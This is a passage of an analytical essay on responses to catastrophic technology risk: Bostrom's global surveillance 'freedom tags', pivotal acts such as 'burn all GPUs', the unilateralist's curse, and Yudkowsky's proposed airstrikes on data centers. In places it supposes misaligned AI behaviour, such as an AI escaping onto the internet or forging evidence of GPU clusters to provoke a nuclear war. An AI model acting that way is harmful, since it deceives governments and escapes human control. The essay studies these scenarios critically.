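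When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Someone who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. People can take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The cameras can see what people type and what appears on their screens, so encryption does not protect against the surveillance.

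The system has some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers. In a variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see the feed without identifying details, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them vote to investigate. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

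According to the paper, watching everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost of monitoring one person for a year falls to about $140. That figure is a condition rather than an estimate, and press accounts have wrongly given it as the price of a tag. Monitoring eight billion people would cost $1.12 trillion a year, which is under 1 percent of world output only if output exceeds $14,000 a head. In 2019 it was roughly $11,000 at market exchange rates, which puts the cost slightly above 1 percent, and roughly $17,000 after adjusting for local prices, which puts it below. The claim holds approximately, provided that the $140 is right.

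The $1.12 trillion a year comes to about 38 cents per person per day for the device, data, software, officers and police. The total cost depends heavily on false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer needed five minutes to clear each alarm, the work would occupy about 370,000 full-time officers. With one false alarm per person per day, it would take about 135 million officers, and paying them $10,000 a year each would cost more than the $1.12 trillion.

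Bostrom suggests that at $140 the system would plausibly pay for itself, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But to get those savings, a government would have to use the tags against ordinary crime from the start. His argument from catastrophe supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, so it gives no reason to use the tags against minor crimes such as shoplifting.

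### What Bostrom recommends

Many readers have taken the panopticon for a policy proposal. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good), attacked it as one. A commenter replied that Bostrom analyzes the system without recommending it. The essay's author then pointed to the paper's opening summary, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with some black balls would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

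The commenter has the stronger argument, because the summary describes what general protection would require without settling whether it is worth the drawbacks. Bostrom says he has found a reason for surveillance and global governance, and that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks the hypothesis 5 percent likely should give that reason about a tenth of the weight that someone who thinks it 50 percent likely does. Bostrom states that he does not judge in the paper whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks because people already know them well. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own the machines.

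In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply written for the same journal, Ćirković also defends Bostrom on this point. Hobson and Corry had warned that "existential security" could serve a global elite. Ćirković thinks they misread a set of measures that grow harsher only as the threat grows.

The misreading is understandable, though, because Bostrom also argues against waiting for proof. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. The authorities might then have only days or even hours to respond, whereas a surveillance system takes years to build. Agreements between states take even longer. For decades both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most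 of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

Bostrom's argument also sets no condition on who would be in charge. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He presents this as a consequence of the argument, not as his preference. The danger of black-ball technologies therefore cannot by itself establish anyone's right to rule, and any requirement of consent needs a separate argument.

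### AI as the danger and as the watchman

The paper lists AI among the technologies that might produce a black ball. A note describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks. Bostrom classes this as a Type 2a vulnerability, which results from the incentives of powerful actors.

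That classification weakens the case for mass surveillance as a response to AI risk. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would do much about Type 2a dangers and thinks it could make them worse, since states with firm control over their citizens have fought the bloodiest wars. While dangerous AI needs huge data centers, inspectors can also monitor chips rather than people, as the treaty proposals recommend. The panopticon would become relevant if someone with ordinary equipment could build a dangerous AI or use one to design a plague.

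Nielsen applies surveillance to AI more directly. Some researchers want AI systems that come with proofs of safety, but he points out that such proofs don't protect people from bad actors, who could build unsafe systems instead. He suggests working on surveillance that can detect catastrophic projects of any kind, with safe superintelligence as one of the results. He argues that surveillance, unlike computing power, tends naturally toward a monopoly, so one well-designed system might cover everyone.

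The panopticon would also need AI, because no state could hire enough people to watch every feed. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that this means giving an AI most of what humans see and hear, together with the ability to send armed men after anyone it considers dangerous. It claims that AI safety researchers all agree this would be a disaster. A commenter answered that nobody had asked the researchers, and that many would accept such access for an AI that reliably shared human aims. The author conceded that he had no survey. The commenter's answer still depends on solving the problem of controlling powerful AI. A government that built the panopticon before that problem was solved would be trusting the kind of system that worries many writers on AI risk.

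Bostrom later discussed human extinction and the risk of government surveillance in the UnHerd interview *How AI will lead to tyranny* (2023), and surveillance, global coordination and the vulnerable world hypothesis in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*. In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, online by February 2026, he said that the most advanced AI models were starting to become capable of strategic thinking and aware of their own situation. If so, the software used to analyse surveillance feeds would also need to be monitored.

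### How many people want mass destruction

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom agrees that such people are rare but thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons.

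One in a million is a guess. Neither group got a nuclear bomb despite having money and organization, which shows how much protection a technology's difficulty provides. The objection therefore applies strongly to weapons that need a skilled team and rare materials, but only weakly to something one person could make at home, because a handful of willing people would then be enough.

Bostrom calculates that if governments halved the willing group instead of watching everybody, the Type 1 risk would fall by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. The effect is small because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker or 10,000. Halving the group prevents disaster only when the number required falls between the new size and the old one. If that number is equally likely to fall within each of five powers of ten, this happens in log₁₀(2) ÷ 5, or about 6 percent, of cases.

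Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and proposes that oppression creates many of its members. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Heavier surveillance could likewise turn more people against humanity, which would seem to justify still heavier surveillance.

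A character in a novel is weak evidence of how often this happens. The calculation about halving the group also implies that if surveillance doubled the number of people who wanted mass destruction, the risk would rise by a similarly small amount. A system that caught nearly all of them would still reduce the risk overall. Ćirković's point is more worrying for a system that works badly, because it could antagonize millions of people and still miss the few who want mass destruction.

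### Whether defenses could be enough

A government might also avoid the danger by steering research. Bostrom rejects a halt to all technological progress, which he thinks is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but doubts that this is enough where destruction has a lasting advantage over defense.

Ćirković would go further and map the space of possible technologies, so that researchers could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the way a good mechanic knows which groups of car parts do what and which tend to fail, without having memorized every part. Such a map might itself be dangerous. Nielsen tells how the weapons designer Ted Taylor hinted in a book that a crude nuclear bomb could be remarkably simple, and how a physicist who read the hints worked out a design.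 Luckily, it needed plutonium, which remains hard to get. A public map of black balls would give attackers far better hints, and a secret one would bring back Szilard's dilemma.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that cheap defenses could make surveillance unnecessary. For example, if a terrorist could infect people for $5 each, the defense might be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. One commenter replied that a black ball, by definition, devastates civilization by default, so anything a mask could stop is not a black ball. Another pointed out that inventing a defense is not enough, because an attacker needs to use a virus only once, in one place, while the vaccine has to reach people everywhere beforehand.

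The point about timing is a serious problem for the defensive strategy. The reply from definition is correct, but it shifts the disagreement to whether any black balls exist, which there is no good way to test. Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world with a "Friendly World", in which such inventions are extremely unlikely. He notes that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings, since fire is much less dangerous in a city with hydrants, fire engines and building codes. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of coated magnesium, though he has not checked the chemistry in detail. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would think one impossible until they understood enough chemistry to start one that burned across the planet. The example shows how a vulnerability could stay hidden, but not how likely one is on Earth.

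### Tyranny and the people who watch

Bostrom accepts that surveillance able to stop every bomb-maker could also help despots resist rebellion, let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs, and make everyone else timid and conventional. A world government would add a single point of failure. If a bad ideology took hold there, the government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe.

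The case for a global panopticon depends on how much it would raise the chance of permanent tyranny as well as how much it would lower the chance of devastation. Nobody has reliable estimates of the numbers involved, but suppose that the vulnerable world hypothesis has a 20 percent chance of being true and that the panopticon would prevent half of the resulting disasters. It would then lower the chance of devastation by 10 percentage points. If it raised the chance of permanent tyranny by more than 10 points, and the two outcomes were equally bad, it would do more harm than good. The comparison may be even less favorable, because civilization could recover from some of the disasters that Bostrom counts as devastation, while a permanent tyranny by definition never ends.

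Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a cruder project begun in a panic. He also suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can run, and showing each official only the information needed for a particular decision. He leaves open how achievable this is in practice.

Nielsen is somewhat more hopeful. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet such companies have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. He does not offer them as a model, and he acknowledges that Apple has no power of life and death over him. The panopticon's operators would have police and drones. His goal is "provably beneficial surveillance", by which he means very strong guarantees of liberty rather than a mathematical proof. He has not produced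 a design, but he thinks designers have a lot of room for improvement because past surveillance agencies had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among organizations with different motives, and faced no effective competition.

Even a well-designed surveillance system might later fall under the control of bad rulers. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that a state which sees everything doesn't need to prevent pandemics to stay rich and powerful, and might even start them to keep its position. At present, a ruler who turned on the population would face revolts and a ruined economy. Bostrom himself warns in a note that a centralized AI police force and robot workers could weaken both restraints. India's sterilization drive ended after voters removed the government, and the record of emergency powers in other countries is further reason to ask who could switch off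 the surveillance tags.

One commenter on the essay suggests that the world may need unusually strong surveillance only for a dangerous period, and only for certain activities. That would be much easier to accept than permanent monitoring of everything. But Bostrom says that if no technology can protect against a weapon once it has been invented, the world will remain vulnerable permanently unless it loses the ability to make that weapon. In that case, it would never be safe to take off the surveillance tags.

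## Pivotal acts by a single developer

In writing on AI risk, a "pivotal act" usually means a single action, taken with a powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. Bostrom's surveillance system would need the cooperation of nearly every government, but a company with a few hundred employees could in principle carry out a pivotal act without anyone else's permission.

### What counts as pivotal

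Yudkowsky, who developed the idea, at first called any event "pivotal" if it would make a large difference a billion years later, whether it saved the world or destroyed it. By late 2021 researchers used the word only for good events, so a pivotal act was an action that makes a large positive difference on that timescale. He kept the definition strict because people can argue that almost any research has some indirect relevance to human survival. A paper on unemployment among truck drivers might help the economy, which might make countries friendlier and an arms race less likely, but he did not count that as pivotal. Even raising the chance of a good future from 50 to 51 percent would not qualify, although he called it highly desirable.

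This definition includes acts that destroy nothing. In one of his examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies could do half a million researcher-years of work on making AI safe in one calendar year.

Yudkowsky (2022) uses the term more narrowly in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. There, a pivotal act is one that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. It is unaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

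### The argument for acting first

If a careful company builds the first AI capable of destroying the world and manages to control it, the company could lock the system away. Yudkowsky thinks this would only delay the disaster, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects five other groups to have the same capability two years after the leader, followed by weaker and weaker groups. In his view, an agreement among the biggest developers would not help for long unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

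His example of a careless rival is Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he accuses of disdaining all talk of safety. He argues that if the careful company built only a harmless system, it would not stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later. The company therefore has to build a system that can, and use it while still ahead.

The same reasoning rules out gentle methods, such as having a chatbot post well-argued scientific comments on social media. Yudkowsky argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop determined rivals. If an easy action could stop them, people could take it now without AI. The company would have to run a system able to kill everyone and rely on the system's design to prevent that, much as the operators of a nuclear reactor rely on its design to prevent a meltdown. It would also have to succeed on the first attempt. AI systems normally learn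 from huge numbers of failures, but a company could not fail a thousand times at disabling the world's computers, if only because people would notice.

Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act if the chance of it killing more than a billion people was less than 50 percent. He would take that risk because he thinks extinction is nearly certain otherwise. If a failure killed everyone, an act with a nearly 50 percent chance of failure would save lives on average only if the risk of extinction without it was about 50 percent or more. People who put that risk at 5 percent would consider themselves far safer without the act, but the company would be risking their lives too.

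### Burning the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". The AI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air, and find and melt the chips used for AI. He says every act he knows of that would work lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies people are willing to discuss seriously. He does not advocate burning all GPUs, and says it slightly overstates how much power a pivotal act needs. He chose an example he does not endorse so that he could tell anyone outraged by it that he is not proposing it.

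He has also said that the act he really has in mind would be easier to carry out safely, though it too is outside the Overton window. One reader asked whether anybody had ever been reassured to hear that he favored something equally extreme instead. Another reader did find it reassuring, because speaking indirectly made clear that the discussion was theoretical. The first reader has a good point, since nobody can work out who would be harmed by an act that its advocate refuses to name.

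The GPU example is specific enough to examine. The same chips run video games, medical imaging and weather forecasts, so people in every country would lose equipment without warning. Factories could also make more chips, so for the effect to last, the machines would have to keep destroying new ones or the company would have to control the factories. The single act would then become a permanent worldwide ban enforced by a private company.

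Some defenders of pivotal acts prefer a milder version, in which the fast copies of human researchers track AI projects everywhere and stop the dangerous ones individually. This would destroy much less property, but the company would still need to watch every project and have the power to stop it. Brain emulation might also arrive after dangerous AI, since it would probably require experiments on human brains and dangerous AI would not.

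### Critch's objections

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, argues that merely planning such an act does harm. He means plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force, and he counts hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, AI-generated media campaigns and threats as force. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought AI companies should do this, and more who joked about melting the chip factories without making clear whether they meant it.

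According to Critch, a company with this plan would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. Other institutions would sense the hostility and stop cooperating. As the company grew, its staff would know each other less well and begin to suspect that colleagues with different opinions might abandon the plan. Once the AI was ready, the staff would most need time to check it, but they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut the company down or defend themselves.

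Rival developers would also react once employees who changed jobs spread word of the plan. They would fear for their property and even their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware might go wrong, and would take more risks to get to AGI first. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published later the same year, Critch adds that the company's own chief executive should worry, because an engineer willing to violate other people's boundaries for the greater good might walk out with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

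Critch does not support these predictions with case studies. Secrecy might prevent some of the harm, but only while every current and former employee kept quiet.

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects continue, one of them will probably cause it eventually. But he denies that the first company to develop AGI must therefore attack the others. Before it had AGI, the company would probably have developed lesser but still surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

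He even wants humanity to have weapons that destroy computer hardware, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, for use against an AI that has escaped onto the internet or a nation that is developing AGI unsafely. He objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build these weapons.

### Sharing the job among many institutions

Critch's alternative to a pivotal act is a "pivotal process", in which many institutions bring about the same result together. He imagines an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment apparently running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but if several states and companies each built a part, the change would be more gradual and cause less alarm. Critch thinks the shared approach would be safer and more practical, though he does not claim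 it will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, including how it would monitor every computer and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are. Another commenter asked what would happen if the emitters were in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia.

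Yudkowsky is right that the immune system would involve a great deal of coercion and much of the monitoring that Bostrom described. But states that build it in stages can negotiate, and their courts and voters can sometimes stop them. If a company used its AI to melt other people's chips, those people would have no chance to negotiate or to stop it first.

Defenders of pivotal acts also argue that caution can do harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked many tests, which prevented any harm from bad tests but left far more infections undetected. Committees might similarly delay the most careful AI project until a reckless one overtook it. They add that even someone who sees only a 10 percent chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to be free to discuss the subject. That is a good reason to allow discussion, but it does not address Critch's warnings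 about companies that form the intention to carry out a pivotal act.

A participant in the online discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific* wants to drop the term because it encourages people to look for heroic actions, while complex systems mostly become safer in other ways. Commercial flying, for example, became safer through decades of accident investigations and small changes to rules and equipment. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody would survive the first serious AI failure to learn from it.

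### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer had good intentions and a healthy working culture, the most optimistic of them would decide for all, because each could take an action that affects everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this statistical problem to an auction, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins and often pays too much. In 1859 Thomas Austin, one of many landowners who could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, released some, thinking that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

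Suppose that a pivotal act would do more harm than good, and that each of *N* groups able to carry it out has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that every group refrains is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With 20 groups and a 5 percent chance of error each, this is about 64 percent. With six groups, the number in Yudkowsky's forecast of a leader and five followers, and the same error rate, it is about 26 percent.

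The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they may well share blind spots. If they all reached identical judgments, the chance would stay at 5 percent however many there were. In practice it would fall between 5 percent and the formula's result. In Yudkowsky's scenario, only the leader can act at first, which also reduces the danger. But a leader that expects rivals to catch up has a reason to hurry, and hurrying makes a mistake more likely.

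The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One method is to require a larger expected benefit as the number of groups grows. In a model where both the true benefits and the errors typically vary by one unit, two groups should each act only if they estimate a benefit above 0.54 units. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1 unit.

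Groups can also defer to existing laws or take a majority vote, but a vote requires deciding who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three parties able to act are in favor, while almost all of the millions of people affected are against. They leave open which group should decide. If the proposal were to destroy the world's GPUs, the voters would be either a handful of AI companies or everybody who depends on computers.

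The curse also affects decisions that any one party can block, such as those subject to a veto in the United Nations Security Council. If a treaty needs 20 states to join and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 64 percent chance of failing. This partly supports Yudkowsky's doubts about cooperation, although a treaty could work without states that cannot build dangerous AI.

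A more general objection is that people who defied their contemporaries often did good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and his coauthors concede the point but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue against discouraging unilateral action.

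*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) better explains why the curse often does little damage. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks such protection is weakest for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories. If a developer misjudged a pivotal act, no later trial would catch the mistake.

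### From pivotal acts to a treaty

MIRI's public position has changed considerably. MIRI's (2017) fundraising appeal included a "strategic background" with a numbered list that some readers took for the organization's own plan. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. MIRI did recommend that developers build systems with the minimum capabilities needed to end the "acute risk period", when AI could cause a catastrophe. It therefore hoped that somebody would carry out something like a pivotal act, but did not plan to do so itself.

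In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that researchers were very unlikely to learn to control smarter-than-human AI in time to prevent extinction. But the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger, so MIRI's new priority was to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward such systems until people understood them far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.

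MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that the halt should last "for a very long time". The following month, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Yudkowsky had already called for states to enforce a halt, by force if necessary, and MIRI later drafted an agreement.

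MIRI had not necessarily come to agree with Critch. A developer can carry out a pivotal act only with an AI it can control, and MIRI no longer expected anyone to have one in time. Yudkowsky and Soares also still hoped to use enhanced researchers. According to a footnote to Bourgon's update, they want humanity to increase human intelligence first, for example by uploading minds to computers, and leave the control of AI to the smarter people who result. Under the new strategy, governments would stop AI development to allow time for this.

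Critch wrote in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to favor pivotal acts, and that he was relieved. Outsiders would find this hard to confirm from a company's published strategy, because a developer that intended to disable its rivals' hardware would have good reason to keep quiet. Announcing the plan would give those rivals time to defend themselves.

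## Airstrikes on data centers and the dispute over violence

Unlike a company planning a pivotal act, a government that wants to deter other countries has to announce in advance what it will use force against. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed such an announcement in *Time* magazine, and people have argued since over whether he was calling for a law or for violence. The argument grew more bitter in April 2026, when a man who feared that AI would cause human extinction allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

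### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked AI developers to pause for six months. According to Futurism, a technology news site, he praised the signatories, who included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but did not sign because he thought the letter did not go far enough. Time's page about him, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, dates his article to 29 March 2023.

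He thought six months was far too short. Researchers took more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he wrote that learning to make a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long.

He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. Governments would shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs, including their own and their militaries'. He considered one exception, for systems trained only to solve problems in biology, but said he would drop it immediately if it complicated matters. Governments would limit the compute allowed for smaller training runs and lower the limit over the years as algorithms improved. They would also track every GPU sold and make agreements to stop the banned work from moving abroad.

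The most controversial sentences concern countries outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence indicates that such a country is building a GPU cluster, the others should fear a violation of the halt more than a war, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to make clear that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

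He did not expect any government to adopt this. In a clarification on Twitter, he called the plan a horrible last resort and said he had spent twenty years trying to create other options.

### What other people said he proposed

Some readers concluded that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons against countries that refused to join. He replied on Twitter that the allies would attack with conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk was that the other country would retaliate with nuclear ones. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. Yudkowsky (2026) added in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a conventional missile is enough to destroy a data center. The misreading was easy to make because he had ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war without saying who might fire first.

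He also objects to people quoting him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he did not use. The web address of Futurism's report on his article contains a similar phrase. "Bombing" describes an airstrike accurately enough, but the phrase leaves out that governments would carry out the strike, after announcing the rule and closing the other large data centers. Someone who truck-bombs a data center in his own country while all the others keep running meets none of these conditions.

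Yudkowsky proposed attacking data centers in nuclear-armed states if those states refused to shut them down, and his targets include countries that never signed the proposed treaty. Some of his defenders understated this by saying he was only describing how a treaty is enforced, but countries enforce most treaties by withdrawing their own cooperation or imposing sanctions.

### Preventing a war by mistake

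Yudkowsky thinks an open threat is safer than a vague one. In his clarification, he wrote that both world wars started because countries were unclear about what would make them fight. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes one view of the Second World War, in which Hitler read Britain's warnings about Poland himself, without having diplomats explain them, and mistook their polite language for a willingness to give way. Yudkowsky thinks Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990.

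The Kuwait case supports him fairly well, since the American ambassador had told Hussein about a week before the invasion that her government took no position on his border dispute. The Polish case is weaker, because clearer wording would not have removed Hitler's reason to doubt Britain. Britain had publicly promised in March 1939 to defend Poland, but it had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before, and Hitler had reason to think it would do so again.

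To show how his policy would work, Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which has an estimated 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a data center that no inspector can monitor. The United States and China tell North Korea that they are terrified and will destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless it shuts down. If diplomacy fails, they carry out the strike. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because its leaders probably know how badly that would end for them. But he would support the strike despite that risk, since he believes that the ban protects all life on Earth.

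The threat deters North Korea from building the data center only if the regime believes it. Suppose the regime would gain *G* from a finished data center, would lose *L* if the allies destroyed it, and puts the probability of a strike at *s*. Building is worth the risk when (1 − *s*) × *G* is greater than *s* × *L*, so the threat works only if *s* is above *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). The regime has to think a strike more than 50 percent likely if the gain equals the loss, and more than 90 percent likely if the gain is nine times the loss.

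A government that agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger would not need deterring, but one that believed it could control a superintelligence would be very hard to deter because it would expect an enormous gain. He therefore insists that the allies must be ready to strike even if they expect nuclear retaliation. If they might back down, North Korea could protect its data center by threatening to retaliate.

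He had made the same point about Russia in 2023. He argued that if the United States, Britain and China had decided they had to destroy a Russian GPU cluster whatever the consequences, it would be very dangerous for Russia to think they were bluffing. He added that this would be true even if the cluster was harmless, because Russia would be misjudging what the three countries were going to do.

Past dealings with North Korea suggest that it might well doubt the threat. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the country's nuclear complex at Yongbyon but negotiated instead, partly because a war would have devastated South Korea. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. It now has dozens, so a similar threat would be believable only if the United States and China both feared the data center more than the bombs. Any retaliation might also hit South Korea or Japan first, rather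 than the countries that ordered the strike.

### Countries that never agreed

Yudkowsky accepts that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance threatening a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He says the plan would be impossible if every country had to join voluntarily. He cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent, and argues that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggests, because Iraq then started a larger and more secret weapons program, most of which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Large data centers are harder to hide, but a government that expected an airstrike would try to hide them.

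One critic imagines Uganda building an AI to find a cure for a disease that plagues the country. Foreign governments that had no treaty with Uganda would order it to stop, and would bomb it if it continued. The critic thinks this would be morally wrong even if those governments compensated Uganda in other ways.

Yudkowsky's general answer depends on who is in danger. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would usually leave the matter to them and the company. Cigarette smoke also harms people nearby, so cities and countries can make their own rules about it. He argues that a superintelligence would kill people everywhere, even if Iceland were the only country that allowed one, and people elsewhere would die without having consented to Iceland's decision.

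That is a good answer if the data center could produce a superintelligence, but a poor one in the Ugandan example, since a system for medical research might be harmless. Yudkowsky is willing to drop the exception for biology, which shows that he would forbid some useful projects to keep the rule simple. The countries that made the rule would decide how much medical research other countries had to give up.

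He nevertheless calls the force in his plan "lawful", meaning that people can predict it and avoid it by obeying known rules. An announced strike could meet that definition and still violate international law, which generally forbids attacks on other states except in self-defense or with the approval of the United Nations Security Council.

### Whether the threat would backfire

The critic who raised the Ugandan example also reversed the roles. In this scenario, China's leader, Xi Jinping, decides that AI is about to destroy humanity and threatens to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. The critic puts the chance that Americans would comply at less than 1 percent, because they would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums. They would probably speed up AI research, take less care over safety and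 hide their data centers. After six months, China would have to back down or start a war between nuclear powers.

This comparison leaves out that, under Yudkowsky's plan, the countries making the threat would have closed their own large data centers, so they would be demanding a sacrifice they had already made. Deterring a country from starting something is also usually easier than making it give up something it already has, and North Korea has no large AI industry to lose. But the halt would cover existing clusters as well as new ones. A nuclear power that already had large clusters and stayed outside the agreement would face much the same demand as the Americans in the critic's example, and might well react the same way.

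The same critic argues that if most countries feared AI enough to risk a nuclear war, they would have better options. They could spend billions or even trillions of dollars on safety research, impose sanctions on a country that broke the ban, or cut off its chips and internet access. These measures would lower the risk from AI and so weaken the case for a dangerous strike. Yudkowsky could accept most of them, since he wants force only after diplomacy has failed. The disagreement is about what to do if a government withstands the sanctions and the data center is nearly finished.

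An airstrike would also depend on intelligence reports, which can be badly wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it did not have. The critic adds that a hostile AI could cause such a mistake deliberately. If it expected to survive a nuclear war, it could spread convincing evidence of secret GPU clusters in Russia and leave humans to fight over them. Such an AI need not exist when governments first make the threat, but they would have to maintain the policy for decades, and AI would presumably get better at forging evidence in that time unless the halt worked very well.

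Yudkowsky's best evidence that governments could enforce a ban without frequent strikes comes from nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against their spread despite hating each other, because neither country's leaders expected to do well out of a nuclear war. He recalls that in the 1940s and 1950s some people had thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring the weapons. An AI ban would also demand very little of ordinary people, who don't smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, so it would need nothing like Bostrom's freedom tags.

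The nuclear precedent shows that rivals can limit a dangerous technology without watching everyone. But North Korea still built nuclear weapons, and the world has survived that failure. On Yudkowsky's premises, a single failure of the same kind in an AI ban would lead to human extinction. He is therefore asking for much stricter enforcement than nuclear controls have had, and whether it would be worth the risk of war depends on how likely extinction is without it.

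### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Critics have long warned that such writing might encourage private violence, and in 2026 they had an example to cite. At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), security staff put out the fire. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building.

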